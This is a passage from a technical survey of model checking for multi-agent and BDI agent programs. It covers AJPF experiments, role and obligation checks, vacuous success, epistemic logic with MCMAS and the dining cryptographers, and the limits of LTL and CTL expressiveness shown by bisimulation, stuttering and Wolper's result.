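Dennis and colleagues tried AJPF on two families of programs in the language GWENDOLEN. In the *contract net*, a manager has one or two tasks and contacts the other agents in turn. An agent volunteers if it can do the task, and the manager accepts the first offer. They checked the property that the manager eventually believes all its goals have been achieved.

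In the auctions, agents send bids to an auctioneer, and the property checked was that the highest bidder eventually believes it has won. Some versions allow coalitions, so agents that could bid 100 and 150 separately can together beat a bid of 200. In the most elaborate version, an agent whose coalition loses stops trusting its partner and looks for another. The number of states grew exponentially with the number of agents, and no system had more than about six agents.

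They also checked six properties on a contract net with three bidding agents and one task, g. Agent 1 is evidently the manager.

| Property | Reading | States |
|---|---|---|
| eventually B_1 g | Agent 1 will believe g | 152 |
| eventually P(g) | g will be true in the environment | 106 |
| always (G_2 g implies eventually A_2 g) | If agent 2 has the goal g, it will perform g | 281 |
| eventually (G_2 g or G_3 g) | Agent 2 or agent 3 will have the goal g | 79 |
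| eventually (I_2 g or I_3 g) | Agent 2 or agent 3 will intend g | 79 |
| always (G_3 respond(g,1) implies eventually (B_2 award(g) or A_3 a)) | If agent 3 has the goal of responding to agent 1 about g, then agent 2 will believe award(g) or agent 3 will perform a | 294 |

Replacing goals with intentions left the number of states at 79, as expected from the search method. AJPF turns the negation of the formula into an automaton that reads the labels along a run and accepts exactly the runs that violate the formula. It then explores pairs consisting of a program state and an automaton state. The temporal operators determine how many states the automaton has. A proposition such as B_1 g appears only as a condition on the automaton's steps, where only its truth value matters. Belief and goal propositions therefore add no more states to the search than a proposition like "x equals 0" would, although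 AJPF still needs time to look up each belief.

The temporal form of a property has a larger effect on the number of states. To refute "eventually φ", AJPF looks for a run on which φ never holds, so it can abandon a run as soon as φ becomes true. For "always (φ implies eventually ψ)", it has to continue to the end of every run in case φ occurs late, and the two properties of this form have the highest state counts. "Eventually B_1 g" needs more states than "eventually P(g)" despite having the same form, probably because the manager learns that the task is done only after it is done.

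Dennis and colleagues then translated the cleaning robots into GWENDOLEN and checked specification 4 again. AJPF covered 23,655 states, a tenth as many as the earlier Java version, but took nine hours. It took about 1.4 seconds per state, compared with 0.3 seconds for that version and 0.0002 seconds for Spin. One transition in AJPF can involve a large part of an agent's reasoning cycle, and the slower inner virtual machine must execute all of it. To limit the number of states, AJPF treats sections such as the start-up phase as indivisible and ignores counters and similar data when it compares states.

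Bordini and colleagues measured these times with a version of Java PathFinder that was already out of date when they published, and by 2011 Dennis and colleagues described the current version as orders of magnitude faster. In the 2018 satellite study, AJPF took about 0.3 seconds per state to check a satellite on which any thruster could fail. Yang and Holvoet still called AJPF "particularly slow" in 2024, when their own largest vGOAL check, of about 46,000 states, took more than seven hours. The states in these studies differ in content, so the figures allow only a rough comparison of the tools.

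### Roles and obligations

When agents from different owners work in the same system, its designers cannot control how each agent is programmed, but they can define roles and attach obligations to those roles. In *Model Checking AORTA*, Jensen (2015) extended AJPF to agents that reason about such roles and obligations. AORTA is a component that a programmer adds to an existing agent. It stores the agent's beliefs about the organisation, including who has which role and what each role has to achieve.

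For example, a library may require borrowers to return books by a deadline. When Bob borrows *1984*, the component records the obligation obl(bob, borrower, return(1984), deadline). If the deadline passes before he returns the book, the component records viol(bob, borrower, return(1984)).

Jensen added two kinds of proposition to AJPF's formulas:

- Org_a f: f is among agent a's beliefs about the organisation;
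- Opt_a f: f is among the options that AORTA has generated for agent a, such as taking on a role or delegating a task.

The model checker evaluates both by inspecting the agent's data, as it does for AJPF's other propositions, so its temporal part did not need to change.

In the test program, two agents, Alice and Bob, write a scientific paper. Alice, the editor, is responsible for a first draft with a title, an abstract and section headings. Bob, the writer, then supplies the sections and references, while Alice writes the conclusion. The writing is simulated. For example, Alice's plan for the abstract only adds the belief that the abstract exists. The checks therefore test whether the agents coordinate their work.

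The table gives six of the twelve published properties. "Time A" is the time AJPF takes to check a formula while building the transition system. "Time B" is the time it takes to check a formula on a system it has already built in full, excluding the roughly ten minutes needed to build all 251 states.

| Property | Result | States (first method) | Time A | Time B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice eventually believes she has the role of editor | holds | 6 | 14 s | under 0.01 s |
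| Alice eventually believes she has the role of writer | fails | 11 | 40 s | under 0.01 s |
| Alice eventually believes that Bob has the role of writer | holds | 21 | 1 min 38 s | 0.015 s |
| Whenever Alice has an obligation to write the abstract, she eventually believes she has written it | holds | 251 | 8 min 46 s | 0.11 s |
| Alice eventually believes the submission version is finished | holds | 167 | 8 min 34 s | under 0.01 s |
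| All the main requirements together | holds | 251 | 13 min 10 s | 15.8 s |

The second property fails, as it should, because Alice never becomes a writer. Checking all twelve properties takes 66 minutes with the first method. The second method takes ten minutes to build the transition system and 19 seconds to check all the properties. The first method is still preferable when a property can be settled within a few states or when the whole system is too large to build.

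Alice is obliged to write the abstract by the time the first draft is complete. The formula in the fourth row does not include this deadline, so it would hold even if she wrote the abstract late and violated her obligation. The formula "Always, not Org_alice viol(alice, editor, wabs)", where wabs stands for writing the abstract, would test whether she met the deadline, provided that AORTA records violations correctly.

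Org propositions are also relative to an agent. Bob's component may record that Bob is a writer before Alice's does, so Jensen checked separately that each agent learns the other's role. A formula cannot express in general that every task reaches an agent able to do it, so the engineer has to write this out for each role and task, although Jensen suggests that software could generate the formulas from the description of the organisation.

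### Vacuous success

The formula "whenever agent r believes p, q follows" is *vacuously* true of any system in which r never believes p. Suppose an engineer wants to check that r goes to its charger whenever it believes its battery is low. The program uses the atom low(battery), but the engineer types low(batery) in the formula. The model checker finds no state in which r believes low(batery), so it returns "yes". It gives no error message, because low(batery) is a valid atom that is never true.

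The model of the environment can have the same effect if it never supplies the percept that would cause the belief. A recent AJPF check may be an example. In *Safe-ROS*, Benjumea, Farrell and Dennis (2025) built a safety agent for a nuclear inspection robot, which must stop immediately if an obstacle comes within 5 cm. AJPF cannot express "immediately", so they verified "always, B too_close implies eventually B stopped". The agent's only plan is to send a stop signal and add the belief stopped when it acquires the belief too_close.

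During the check, Java code replaces the robot's laser scanner and supplies percepts at random. The code printed in the paper supplies only the percept `stopped`, never `too_close`. If the full program does the same, the agent never believes it is too close to anything, and the property would hold even if the agent had no plan. The robot stopped for obstacles in simulation and in the laboratory, so the plan appears to work, but those tests covered only some situations. If the Java code also supplied `too_close` at random, the check would test the plan.

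Vacuous results are common, and most of the research on them is about hardware. *Enhanced Vacuity Detection in Linear Temporal Logic* (Armoni, Fix and colleagues, 2003) quotes a verification group at IBM in Haifa, which found that typically 20% of specifications passed vacuously in the first runs on a new design. The group said these passes always pointed to a real problem in the design, the specification or the model of the environment.

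The simplest way to detect the problem is to also check "always, not Bp". If this holds, r never believes p and the original result was vacuous. If it fails, the counterexample is a run on which r comes to believe p. Armoni and colleagues describe handwritten checks of this kind as the usual practice in industry at the time.

One specification can sometimes show that another's condition occurs. In the cleaning-robot study, specification 4 guarantees that r1 intends continue(check) at some point on every run. An AgentSpeak agent desires whatever it intends, so the condition of specification 5 also occurs on every run. Specification 5 then guarantees that r1 moves to the next square, which is the condition of specification 6. Therefore, neither specification 5 nor specification 6 held merely because its condition never occurred.

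Software can also check for vacuity. In the general definition, a formula holds vacuously if some part of it could be replaced with anything and the formula would still hold. Kupferman and Vardi showed that a single replacement is enough to test each occurrence of a part. The tool substitutes "true" if the occurrence is under an odd number of negations and "false" if it is under an even number, which makes the formula as hard to satisfy as possible.

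In "always, Bp implies eventually Bq", Bp is under one negation, since "Bp implies" means "not Bp or". The two replacements work as follows:

- Replacing Bq with "false" gives "always, not Bp". If this holds, r never believes p.
- Replacing Bp with "true" gives "always eventually Bq". If this holds, r keeps coming to believe q whether or not it believes p.

The persistence formula, "always, G f implies (G f weak until B f)", is harder to test because G f occurs twice, once under a negation and once not, so no single replacement makes both occurrences as demanding as possible. In such cases, Armoni and colleagues let the truth value of G f change arbitrarily from step to step. If the formula still holds, the agent's actual goals did not affect the result. The method adds only one Boolean variable to the model, and testing a whole formula takes at most about one extra model-checking run per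 part.

Some vacuous results are harmless. *Vacuity in practice* (Ben-David, Copty and colleagues) cites studies in which engineers did not regard every vacuous pass as a problem. For example, a rule about what r does when its gripper jams will pass vacuously in a model without jams, and the engineer may have left jams out on purpose. Vacuity checking is also used on automatically written specifications, as in *LASA* (2025), which applies it to security properties that language models generate for computer chips.

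Vacuity detection also misses some misspellings. "Always, not B collision" is a typical safety requirement, and it passes if the engineer misspells "collision". Replacing the misspelt belief with "true" makes the formula false, so the belief affects the result, and by the general definition the pass is not vacuous. To catch this mistake, an engineer can compare the atoms in the formula with those in the program, or make the agent acquire the forbidden belief and confirm that the check fails.

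## Knowledge, and beliefs about beliefs

A tool checks whether Bd is true by looking in one agent's memory. In a separate line of research, an agent *knows* p if its information rules out every situation in which p is false, whether or not the agent has stored p as a belief. Engineers can use this definition to check that no participant in a protocol could work out a secret, or that one agent knows what another knows.

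### Interpreted systems

*Model Checking Temporal Epistemic Logic* (Lomuscio and Penczek, 2015) describes the usual model, an *interpreted system*. Each agent has a set of possible *local states*, and so does the environment. A *global state* consists of one local state from each set. Each agent chooses among the actions that its protocol permits in its local state, and the combined actions determine the next global state.

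Two global states are *indistinguishable* to agent i if i has the same local state in both. The formula K_i φ, "agent i knows φ", is true in a global state if φ is true in every reachable global state that i cannot distinguish from it. The present state is always one of these, so whatever an agent knows is true, whereas beliefs in the possible-worlds logic KD45 may be false. Agents are logically omniscient about what they know, as they are about their beliefs in KD45.

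In the parcel example, let the local state of robot r be its belief base and goal base, and let the environment's local state record whether the parcel has been delivered.

| State | Label | States that r cannot distinguish from it | K_r d |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | {Gd} | s0, s1 | false |
| s1 | {d, Gd} | s0, s1 | false |
| s2 | {d, Bd} | s2 | true |

At s2, r believes and knows that the parcel has been delivered. At s1 the parcel has also been delivered, but r's memory is the same as at s0, so r does not know this.

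Now suppose the sensor can give a false reading. From s0 the system can also move to a new state s3, where the parcel has not been delivered but r has the same beliefs and goals as at s2. The label of s3 is {Bd}, and r stays there because it believes it has finished. The label of s2 and r's memory there have not changed. But r cannot distinguish s2 from s3, and d is false at s3, so K_r d is now false at s2, even on a run where the sensor works correctly, because r's memory would be the same if the sensor had failed.

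Knowledge therefore depends on the whole set of reachable states. A tool can evaluate Bd from r's belief base alone, but to evaluate K_r d it must also find which global states are compatible with what r has stored.

An engineer can check whether a stored belief amounts to knowledge by testing an ordinary invariant, because "always, Bd implies K_r d" holds exactly when "always, Bd implies d" does. If r has the belief in one state, it also has it in every state it cannot distinguish from that one. If the belief is never false, d is therefore true in all those states, which means r knows d. The other direction follows because whatever r knows is true.

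The requirement "always, K_r d implies Bd" fails if r's memory guarantees that d is true but r has not stored d. For example, r might store the belief that somebody has signed for the parcel, which it acquires only after a delivery, but have no rule for inferring d from it.

### Time and memory

The definition above compares only the agent's present local states. *MCMAS* (Lomuscio, Qu and Raimondi, 2015) calls this the observational semantics. Other definitions give the agent more information. Under the *clock* semantics, studied in *The Complexity of Epistemic Model Checking* (Huang and van der Meyden, 2011), two situations are indistinguishable only if the agent's observation and the time are the same in both. Under the shared-clock version of *perfect recall*, the agent's whole history of local states must also match.

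In the run that goes straight from s0 to s3, r acquires the belief d after one step, whereas a real delivery takes at least two steps because the system has to pass through s1.

| Steps taken on this run | Observational | Clock | Perfect recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | r does not know whether d | r knows "not d" | r knows "not d" |
| Two or more | r does not know whether d | r does not know whether d | r knows "not d" |

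After one step, an agent with a clock can rule out s2. After two steps, s2 is possible again, so an agent with only a clock loses this knowledge. An agent with perfect recall keeps it, because it remembers having the belief after one step, and no real delivery produces the belief that soon.

In three of these cells, r knows that the parcel has not been delivered, but its belief base contains the belief that it has. Both can be true because K_r describes what follows from r's information, and r's program need not derive that conclusion. A check that r knows something therefore does not show that r will act on it.

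According to Lomuscio and colleagues, the observational semantics does not increase the complexity of model checking with CTL. The same is true with ATL, a logic about what groups of agents can bring about, but perfect recall makes model checking undecidable for ATL. For linear time with perfect recall, *Model Checking Knowledge and Linear Time*, by Engelhardt, Gammie and van der Meyden, shows that the memory needed grows only polynomially if there is a single agent or if all communication is by synchronous broadcast.

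### What an agent could work out

Knowledge is especially useful for secrecy requirements, and the standard example is Chaum's *dining cryptographers*. Three cryptographers have finished dinner, and either one of them or the US National Security Agency (NSA) has paid the bill anonymously. They want to find out which without exposing a colleague. Each flips a coin that only they and their right-hand neighbour can see. Each then announces whether the two coins they can see match, except that a cryptographer who paid announces the opposite.

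Every coin affects two announcements, so if nobody lies, the number of announced differences is even. An odd number means one of the cryptographers paid. Lomuscio and Penczek require that if the number is odd and agent 1 did not pay, agent 1 knows that agent 2 or agent 3 paid but does not know which. They report that this requirement holds.

It holds because agent 1 cannot see one of the coins. Suppose that coin shows heads and agent 2 paid. If the coin had shown tails and agent 3 had paid, all three announcements would have been unchanged. Agent 1 cannot distinguish these two situations, so it does not know who paid.

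A stored-belief proposition would not test this, because "Always, not B_1 paid(2)" holds for any program that never stores the atom paid(2), even if the announcements revealed who paid.

The result depends on what the modeller includes in the local states. In Lomuscio and Penczek's model, an agent's local state records whether its two coins match, whether it paid, and whether the number of differences is odd or even. A real diner could also remember each announcement. Leaving information out of a local state makes the agent appear more ignorant, so a secrecy check can pass when it should not. This protocol is still safe, because the argument about the hidden coin also holds for an agent that remembers both of its coins and every announcement.

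### How MCMAS computes knowledge

MCMAS is an open-source model checker for interpreted systems. It first works out all the reachable states and then labels them with K_i φ in three steps:

1. Find the states where φ is false.
2. Add every state that agent i cannot distinguish from one of them.
3. Label all the other reachable states with K_i φ.

In the original parcel system, d is false only at s0. The second step adds s1, so only s2 gets the label K_r d. With s3 in the system, d is false at s0 and s3. The second step then adds s1 and s2, so no state gets the label.

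From then on, the CTL algorithm treats K_r d like any other label. The formula "A always (d implies A eventually K_r d)" requires that whenever the parcel has arrived, r will eventually know it. The formula holds in the three-state system and fails in the four-state one. Lomuscio and Penczek point out that the computation resembles the one for "A next φ", but uses indistinguishability between states instead of the steps between them.

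A tool can evaluate Bd as soon as it reaches a state, but K_r d may turn out to be false at s2 because of a state that the search finds much later. A counterexample showing that r does not know d at s2 also needs two runs, one to s2 and one to s3.

MCMAS encodes each state as a string of bits and represents a set of states by a Boolean formula about those bits, so it does not have to list the states one by one. It stores the formula as an *ordered binary decision diagram*, which merges the repeated parts of a decision tree. For example, the tree for "a or (b and c)" has seven decision points, while the diagram has three. Indistinguishability is easy to express in this form, because two states are indistinguishable to agent i when the bits for i's local state are the same in both. Lomuscio and Penczek put the practical limit at around 10^12 reachable states, depending on the example.

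A model checker can also save work by skipping redundant orderings of independent actions. If the formula mentions agents' knowledge, the checker can follow just one of several possible actions only if that action doesn't change the local state of any of those agents. Lomuscio and Penczek report a test with n trains that share a tunnel, where a train in the tunnel must know that no other train is there. The number of states fell from more than 2^(n+1) to 4n − 1, or from over 2,000 to 39 for ten trains. For the dining cryptographers, the same technique brought almost no benefit with CTL formulas.

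Engineers describe the system in ISPL (Interpreted Systems Programming Language). For each agent, they declare variables, actions, a protocol and rules for updating the variables. In Lomuscio and Penczek's example, a sender transmits one bit over an unreliable channel. The sender has a variable "bit" and a true-or-false variable "ack". Its protocol makes it send the bit while "ack" is false and do nothing once "ack" is true. "Ack" becomes true when the receiver sends an acknowledgement and the environment delivers it.

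A separate part of the program, the *evaluation*, defines the atomic propositions as conditions on these variables. In an ISPL version of the parcel robot, the engineer could define Bd as true when a particular variable of r is true, and d as true when a variable of the environment is true. MCMAS derives K_r d from r's variables and the reachable states, so the engineer does not define it.

### Local propositions

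Before there were dedicated tools, van der Hoek and Wooldridge found a way to check knowledge with an ordinary LTL model checker. They replaced each knowledge formula with a *local proposition*, a formula that has the same truth value in any two states that the agent cannot tell apart. Someone had to find a suitable local proposition for each formula by hand.

Su (2004) automated this step in *Model Checking Temporal Logics of Knowledge in Distributed Systems*. Each agent can observe only some of the system's variables. If φ contains no temporal operators, K_i φ becomes "for all values of the variables that i cannot observe, if the state is reachable, then φ". The result depends only on variables that i can observe. Su also handles formulas with temporal operators by adding a variable for each temporal subformula.

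In the parcel example, r can observe Bd and Gd but not d. Without s3, the only reachable state where d is false is s0, which has Gd but not Bd, so K_r d is equivalent to "not (Gd and not Bd)". This is true only at s2 among the reachable states, so K_r d has the same truth value as Bd in all of them. Including s3 adds a second condition, "not (Bd and not Gd)", and no reachable state satisfies both.

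Given the set of reachable states, K_r d is a statement about r's own memory, but the rest of the system determines which statement. K_r d is equivalent to Bd if the sensor is reliable and to "false" if the sensor can fail, and r's program does not determine which case applies.

Lomuscio and Penczek leave beliefs, goals and intentions out of their survey. They note that other researchers often treat these attitudes simply as propositions in a temporal language, which makes the work technically very different.

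### Knowledge about knowledge

The algorithm for K_i φ works for any φ whose states it has already labelled, so φ can itself be about knowledge. Suppose the receiver in the ISPL example acknowledges the bit only after receiving it. Then, whenever "ack" is true, the sender knows that the receiver has the bit. But if the receiver's local state contains only the bit, the receiver never knows that the sender knows this, because its local state is the same whether or not the acknowledgement reached the sender.

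A fact is *common knowledge* in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The algorithm checks this without infinitely many formulas by testing whether the fact is true in every state that can be reached through a chain of pairs of states, each indistinguishable to at least one member of the group. When the dining cryptographers announce an even number of differences, it becomes common knowledge among them that none of them paid.

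Stored beliefs are harder to nest. Because AJPF allows only atoms after B_a, a programmer must represent "a believes that b believes f" with a separate atom, such as believes(b,f). The engineer can test whether this atom matches b's belief base by checking the property "always, B_a believes(b,f) implies B_b f". Each further level of nesting requires another atom and more code to keep it up to date.

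### A state machine for each point of view

In the late 1990s, Benerecetti, Giunchiglia and Serafini proposed using a separate state machine for each agent's view of another agent. A nested belief is an atomic proposition in one machine, and its truth there is linked to the states of the next machine. Su calls the semantics of their logics unusual because it is not based on standard possible-worlds models.

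Bourahla and Benmohamed (2005), in *Model Checking Multi-Agent Systems*, take a similar approach, although they do use possible worlds. In their example, a sender reads news about p and informs a receiver only if it believes the receiver lacks the correct information. The sender's machine has atomic propositions such as "the receiver believes p". Each proposition that is true in the sender's current state restricts which states of the receiver's machine are accessible. A belief about the receiver's beliefs is then true if its content holds in all the accessible states.

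Suppose the receiver's machine has four states, one for each combination of truth values of p and q. If the sender attributes only the belief "p or q" to the receiver, three states are accessible. If the sender attributes the belief p, two states are accessible, and "p or q" is true in both, so the sender also believes that the receiver believes "p or q". With bare atoms such as believes(b,f), the programmer would have to add this consequence by hand.

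One of their sample requirements is that the sender will eventually believe that the receiver either believes p or believes "not p". This concerns only what the sender believes about the receiver, which may be wrong. Nested knowledge can't be wrong in this way, because if the sender knows that the receiver knows p, the receiver does know p.

### Nested attitudes in MABLE

*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) presents MABLE, a programming language similar to C in which agents can store nested beliefs, desires and intentions. An agent's belief set can contain sets representing the attitudes of other agents. To check whether agent 2 believes that agent 1 believes "a = 10", the program searches agent 2's belief set for the set representing agent 1's beliefs, then searches that set for "a = 10".

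Nesting matters mainly for communication. In MABLE, developers define how each type of message affects its recipient separately from the agents' programs. They can make agents credulous, so that the recipient of an "inform" message believes its content, or sceptical, so that the recipient comes to believe only that the sender intends the recipient to believe it.

Wooldridge and colleagues checked whether, whenever agent 1 informs agent 2 that a = 10, agent 2 eventually believes it. This holds for credulous agents, but for sceptical ones it depends on what their programs do with the nested belief. The researchers also checked sincerity, which requires agent 1 to believe that a = 10 whenever it sends that message. Sincerity held until they allowed agents to send messages without believing them and deleted the line that gave agent 1 the belief.

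The MABLE compiler translates the program and the claims into input for the LTL model checker SPIN. It introduces a new atomic proposition for each statement that appears inside an attitude, so even a belief about an intention about a belief becomes an atomic proposition. Wooldridge and colleagues acknowledge that this greatly increases the number of states. With three agents and three attitudes, there are 9 possible propositions about a single fact at the first level of nesting, 81 at the second and 729 at the third. The compiler therefore generates nested attitudes only where they are needed.

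It is hard to tell from the published times how much this helps. For a task-allocation program of about 250 lines, two properties took around six minutes each to check on a 500 MHz computer, but neither property refers to a belief, desire or intention.

### Belief, desire and intention as relations between worlds

*On the Model-Checking of Branching-time Temporal Logic with BDI Modalities* (La Torre and Parlato, 2020) shows how to check CTL formulas with Rao and Georgeff's belief, desire and intention operators when each possible world is a tree of branching futures that can run forever. A Kripke structure describes each world, and automata determine which worlds are accessible for belief, desire and intention at each moment, so the agent's beliefs, desires and intentions can change as events occur.

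In their example, a robot can fetch beer from a refrigerator or answer the door. It may be uncertain whether there is beer and whether somebody is at the door, which gives four possible worlds for its beliefs. All four are accessible at first. When the doorbell rings, the robot rules out the two worlds without a visitor, and when it finds the refrigerator empty, it rules out the worlds with beer.

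They give two sample requirements. The first is that whenever the robot believes there is beer, it can possibly bring some back, and they report that this holds. The second replaces "possibly" with "always", and they report that it fails. In the model as printed, however, the robot never believes there is beer, because there is always an accessible world without it. Both formulas are therefore vacuously true, including the one reported to fail. The example would work if the automaton ruled out the worlds without beer once the robot had found a can.

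Checking such formulas takes a lot of computation in the worst case. The algorithm builds a graph whose nodes record the current world, the present state of every world and the states of the three automata. Each additional three-state world can triple the number of nodes. Ten independent yes-or-no uncertainties give 1,024 worlds, so the worst-case bound grows extremely fast with the number of facts the agent is unsure about.

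La Torre and Parlato prove that the problem is PSPACE-complete. An algorithm can solve it using polynomial memory, but it is at least as hard as every other problem that can be solved this way, and no polynomial-time algorithm is known for it. The result holds even if formulas use only the belief operator and the accessible worlds never change. Ordinary CTL model checking, by contrast, takes polynomial time. Their prototype checked a few small variants of the robot example in under a second each, but these tests do not show how it would perform with many worlds.

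Someone also has to write the automata that determine what the agent believes. *Observation-based Model for BDI-Agents* (Su, Sattar and colleagues) avoids this by extending interpreted systems so that each agent has a set of runs it considers possible, a subset it desires, and a set of runs that fit its intentions. An agent believes φ if, on the runs it considers possible, φ holds at every point where its local state is the same as it is now.

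For the parcel robot, the runs considered possible could be those on which the sensor works. The system never enters s3 on these runs, so r believes d at both s2 and s3, which agrees with the label Bd, although it does not know d at either. The robot then believes what it would know if its sensor were reliable. A tool can compute belief in much the same way as knowledge, and the assumption about the sensor is explicit in the model.

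This definition also has two drawbacks. First, if r's local state occurs on none of the runs it considers possible, r believes everything. To prevent this, Su and colleagues let an agent have several sets of runs in order of priority and use the first that fits its local state. Second, an agent desires whatever it believes, because it considers every desired run possible. For example, a patient who believes that a filling will hurt also desires the pain.

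*A Complete Mental Temporal Logic for Intelligent Agents* (Cao, 2025) extends CTL with belief, preference and intention. An agent again believes whatever is true in all accessible states, but each state also has a list of the sets of states that the agent intends. The agent intends φ if the set of states where φ is true is on that list. The patient can therefore intend to have a filling without intending the pain, unless the patient believes that each occurs exactly when the other does.

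Cao provides a complete set of axioms, proves that the logic is decidable and gives a model-checking algorithm. Under the axioms, an agent that intends φ believes that it intends φ, and an agent that does not intend φ believes that it does not. An agent program that stores its beliefs and intentions separately might satisfy neither condition, so an engineer would have to check both before using this logic to verify the program.

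## Distinctions that disappear when states are reduced to labels

The truth of an LTL or CTL formula depends only on the labels and the steps between states, so two agents can work in different ways and still satisfy exactly the same formulas. An engineer can often recover a lost distinction by adding atomic propositions. The number of states stays the same if a tool can compute the new proposition from data already in the state, but a proposition that records something the state does not store, such as an earlier event, can split one state into several.

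### When no formula can separate two systems

Take two transition systems with the same atomic propositions, in which every state has at least one outgoing step. A *bisimulation* between them is a set of pairs (s, s′), with s from one system and s′ from the other, that meets three conditions for every pair:

- s and s′ have the same label;
- for every step from s to a state t, there is a step from s′ to a state t′ such that (t, t′) is also in the set;
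- for every step from s′ to a state t′, there is a step from s to a state t such that (t, t′) is also in the set.

Two systems are bisimilar if some bisimulation pairs every initial state of each system with an initial state of the other. Bisimilar systems satisfy the same LTL and CTL formulas.

The proof starts by copying paths. Suppose s0 and s0′ form a pair and a path runs through s0, s1, s2 and so on. By the second condition, s0′ has a step to a partner of s1, which has a step to a partner of s2, and so on forever. This copy has the same labels as the original path at every position. An LTL formula depends only on the labels along a run, so if it fails on a run of one system, it also fails on the copy of that run in the other.

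For CTL, the proof shows by induction on the length of the formula that paired states satisfy the same formulas. It only has to cover five operators, because all the others can be defined from them. Paired states agree on atomic propositions because they have the same label, and "not" and "or" preserve this agreement. If "E next φ" holds at s, there is a step from s to a state where φ holds. The matching step from s′ leads to a partner of that state, where φ also holds by the induction hypothesis. If "E (φ until ψ)" or "E always φ" holds at s, some path from s satisfies "φ until ψ" or "always φ". By the induction hypothesis, the matching path from s′ does too, so the formula also holds at s′.

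This theorem allows Yang and Holvoet to apply verification results for a transition system to the vGOAL program it represents. It does not cover the knowledge operator, because two bisimilar systems may differ in which states r cannot tell apart.

Conversely, if two states satisfy the same formulas of CTL*, a logic that contains both LTL and CTL, they are bisimilar. De Nicola and Vaandrager report this result, by Browne and colleagues, in *Three Logics for Branching Bisimulation* (1995). Efficient algorithms can decide whether two states of a finite system are bisimilar, so before writing any formula, an engineer can check whether the labels are detailed enough to distinguish two designs.

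LTL cannot distinguish some systems that CTL can. Suppose a robot drives from its base to dock 1 or dock 2. In one design, the robot chooses the dock before leaving, so there are two driving states, each leading to one dock. In another, it chooses on the way, so a single driving state leads to both docks. If every driving state has the label {driving}, the two designs produce the same sequences of labels and satisfy the same LTL formulas. But the CTL formula "A next (E next dock1 and E next dock2)" holds only for the robot that chooses on the way.

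### The reason for dropping a goal

Suppose the parcel robot r drops its goal when it believes it has delivered the parcel, while a second robot drops its goal when a timer runs out, two steps after the start. The modeller assumes that the gripper never fails, so both robots pass through the same labels: {Gd}, then {d, Gd}, then {d, Bd} forever. Pairing the states in order gives a bisimulation. Both robots satisfy "Gd weak until Bd", and no formula over d, Bd and Gd distinguishes them.

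Adding the proposition "timeout", which is true once the timer has made a robot give up its goal, distinguishes the two robots, because "always not timeout" holds only for r. A better model of the environment would also distinguish them. If the first attempt to drop the parcel can fail, the robot with the timer can reach a state where it has neither the goal nor the belief, which violates "Gd weak until Bd". The original model left out the cases in which a robot's reason for giving up its goal affects what happens to the parcel.

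Recording why a goal ended adds states in some programs but not in others. The extended version of CAN already stores whether each event has succeeded or failed, so a proposition about this adds no states. A program that deletes finished goals has to keep a record of them instead, which gives each goal three possible statuses (active, achieved and timed out) rather than two (present and absent). For ten independent goals, this raises the number of combinations from 1,024 to 59,049.

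### Counting repeated labels

AJPF's formulas lack the operator "next", so they also cannot express how many times in a row a label occurs. Suppose r delivers the parcel at the first attempt on one run and at the third attempt on another. The label {Gd} occurs once at the start of the first run and three times at the start of the second. Computer scientists call such repetition *stuttering*. If two runs become identical when every block of identical labels is shortened to a single label, no LTL formula without "next" can distinguish them. Such formulas can still distinguish runs by which labels occur and in what order.

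An engineer therefore cannot use these labels in AJPF to require that r make at most three attempts. With a "next" operator, the engineer could express this requirement by stating that "Gd and not d" never holds at four consecutive positions.

Dennis and colleagues note that leaving out the "next" operator also simplifies their algorithm. Peleska and Huang point out that a run is a series of snapshots, and the system may change between them. Leaving out "next" ensures that a formula's verdict does not change if a tool takes extra snapshots while the label stays the same.

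One extra proposition makes "next" definable again. Let "tick" be true at the start and change its value at every step. Then "next φ" is equivalent to the following formula:

(tick and (tick until (not tick and φ))) or (not tick and (not tick until (tick and φ)))

If tick is true now, it is false at the next position. The first half of the formula requires tick to stay true until a position where tick is false and φ holds, which can only be the next position. The second half works the same way when tick is false now.

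The extra bit at most doubles the number of states. In AJPF, a programmer could add this bit to the agent's beliefs and choose what counts as a step. If the bit changes with every attempt rather than every reasoning cycle, each attempt counts as a step in the formula.

Browne and colleagues extended the idea from single runs to branching systems, and De Nicola and Vaandrager report that the resulting *stuttering equivalence* matches CTL* without "next". Loops need care, because two robots can both produce a block of {Gd} labels followed by a delivery but differ on whether "eventually Bd" holds. It fails for the parcel robot, which can stay in s0 forever, but holds for a robot whose gripper fails at most twice, because that robot must eventually leave s0.

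A *divergence-blind* version of the equivalence ignores whether a system can stay in one block forever, so a tool that used it to merge states could change whether an "eventually" formula holds. De Nicola and Vaandrager match a logic to this version by also counting paths that stop early. In that logic, "A eventually Bd" fails for both robots, because a path can stop before the delivery.

### Requirements about every second step

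LTL cannot express some patterns, even with "next". In *Temporal Logic Can Be More Expressive*, Wolper (1983) gives the example of a program that must check for some condition every n steps and may or may not check at other times. If a robot r must read its smoke sensor at every second step, and p means "r reads the sensor", then p must hold at positions 0, 2, 4 and so on.

Requiring p to hold at the start and then alternate with "not p" is too strict, because it rules out a robot that reads the sensor at every step.

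To prove that no LTL formula expresses this requirement, Wolper considers runs on which p is true at the first i positions, false at position i and true at every later position. Such a run meets the requirement if i is odd and violates it if i is even. Wolper shows by induction that a formula with n "next" operators has the same truth value on every such run with i greater than n.

In the main case of the induction, "next φ" is true on one of these runs exactly when φ is true on the run with i reduced by one, and φ contains one "next" fewer. For "always φ", φ must hold from every position of the run. By the induction hypothesis, φ has the same truth value from every position with more than n positions left before the gap. Once only n remain, the rest of the run is the same for every i. A formula with five "next" operators therefore cannot distinguish i = 6 from i = 7, although the robot misses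 a required reading only when i = 6.

The alternating proposition solves this problem too. If tick is true at even positions, the requirement becomes the invariant "always, tick implies p". For a reading at every nth step, the model needs a counter with n values, which multiplies the number of states by at most n.

Wolper prefers to change the logic rather than the model. One option is to allow quantification over propositions, so that a formula can express that there exists some alternating proposition q such that "always, q implies p". But the time needed to decide whether a formula in such a logic is satisfiable grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials.

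Wolper's own extension instead adds operators defined by simple grammars. The rules "V0 becomes v1 V1" and "V1 becomes v2 V0" generate the infinite word v1 v2 v1 v2... Substituting p for v1 and "true" for v2 gives exactly the requirement about the sensor. The extended logic can express any pattern a regular expression can describe, and deciding satisfiability is PSPACE-complete, as it is for LTL.

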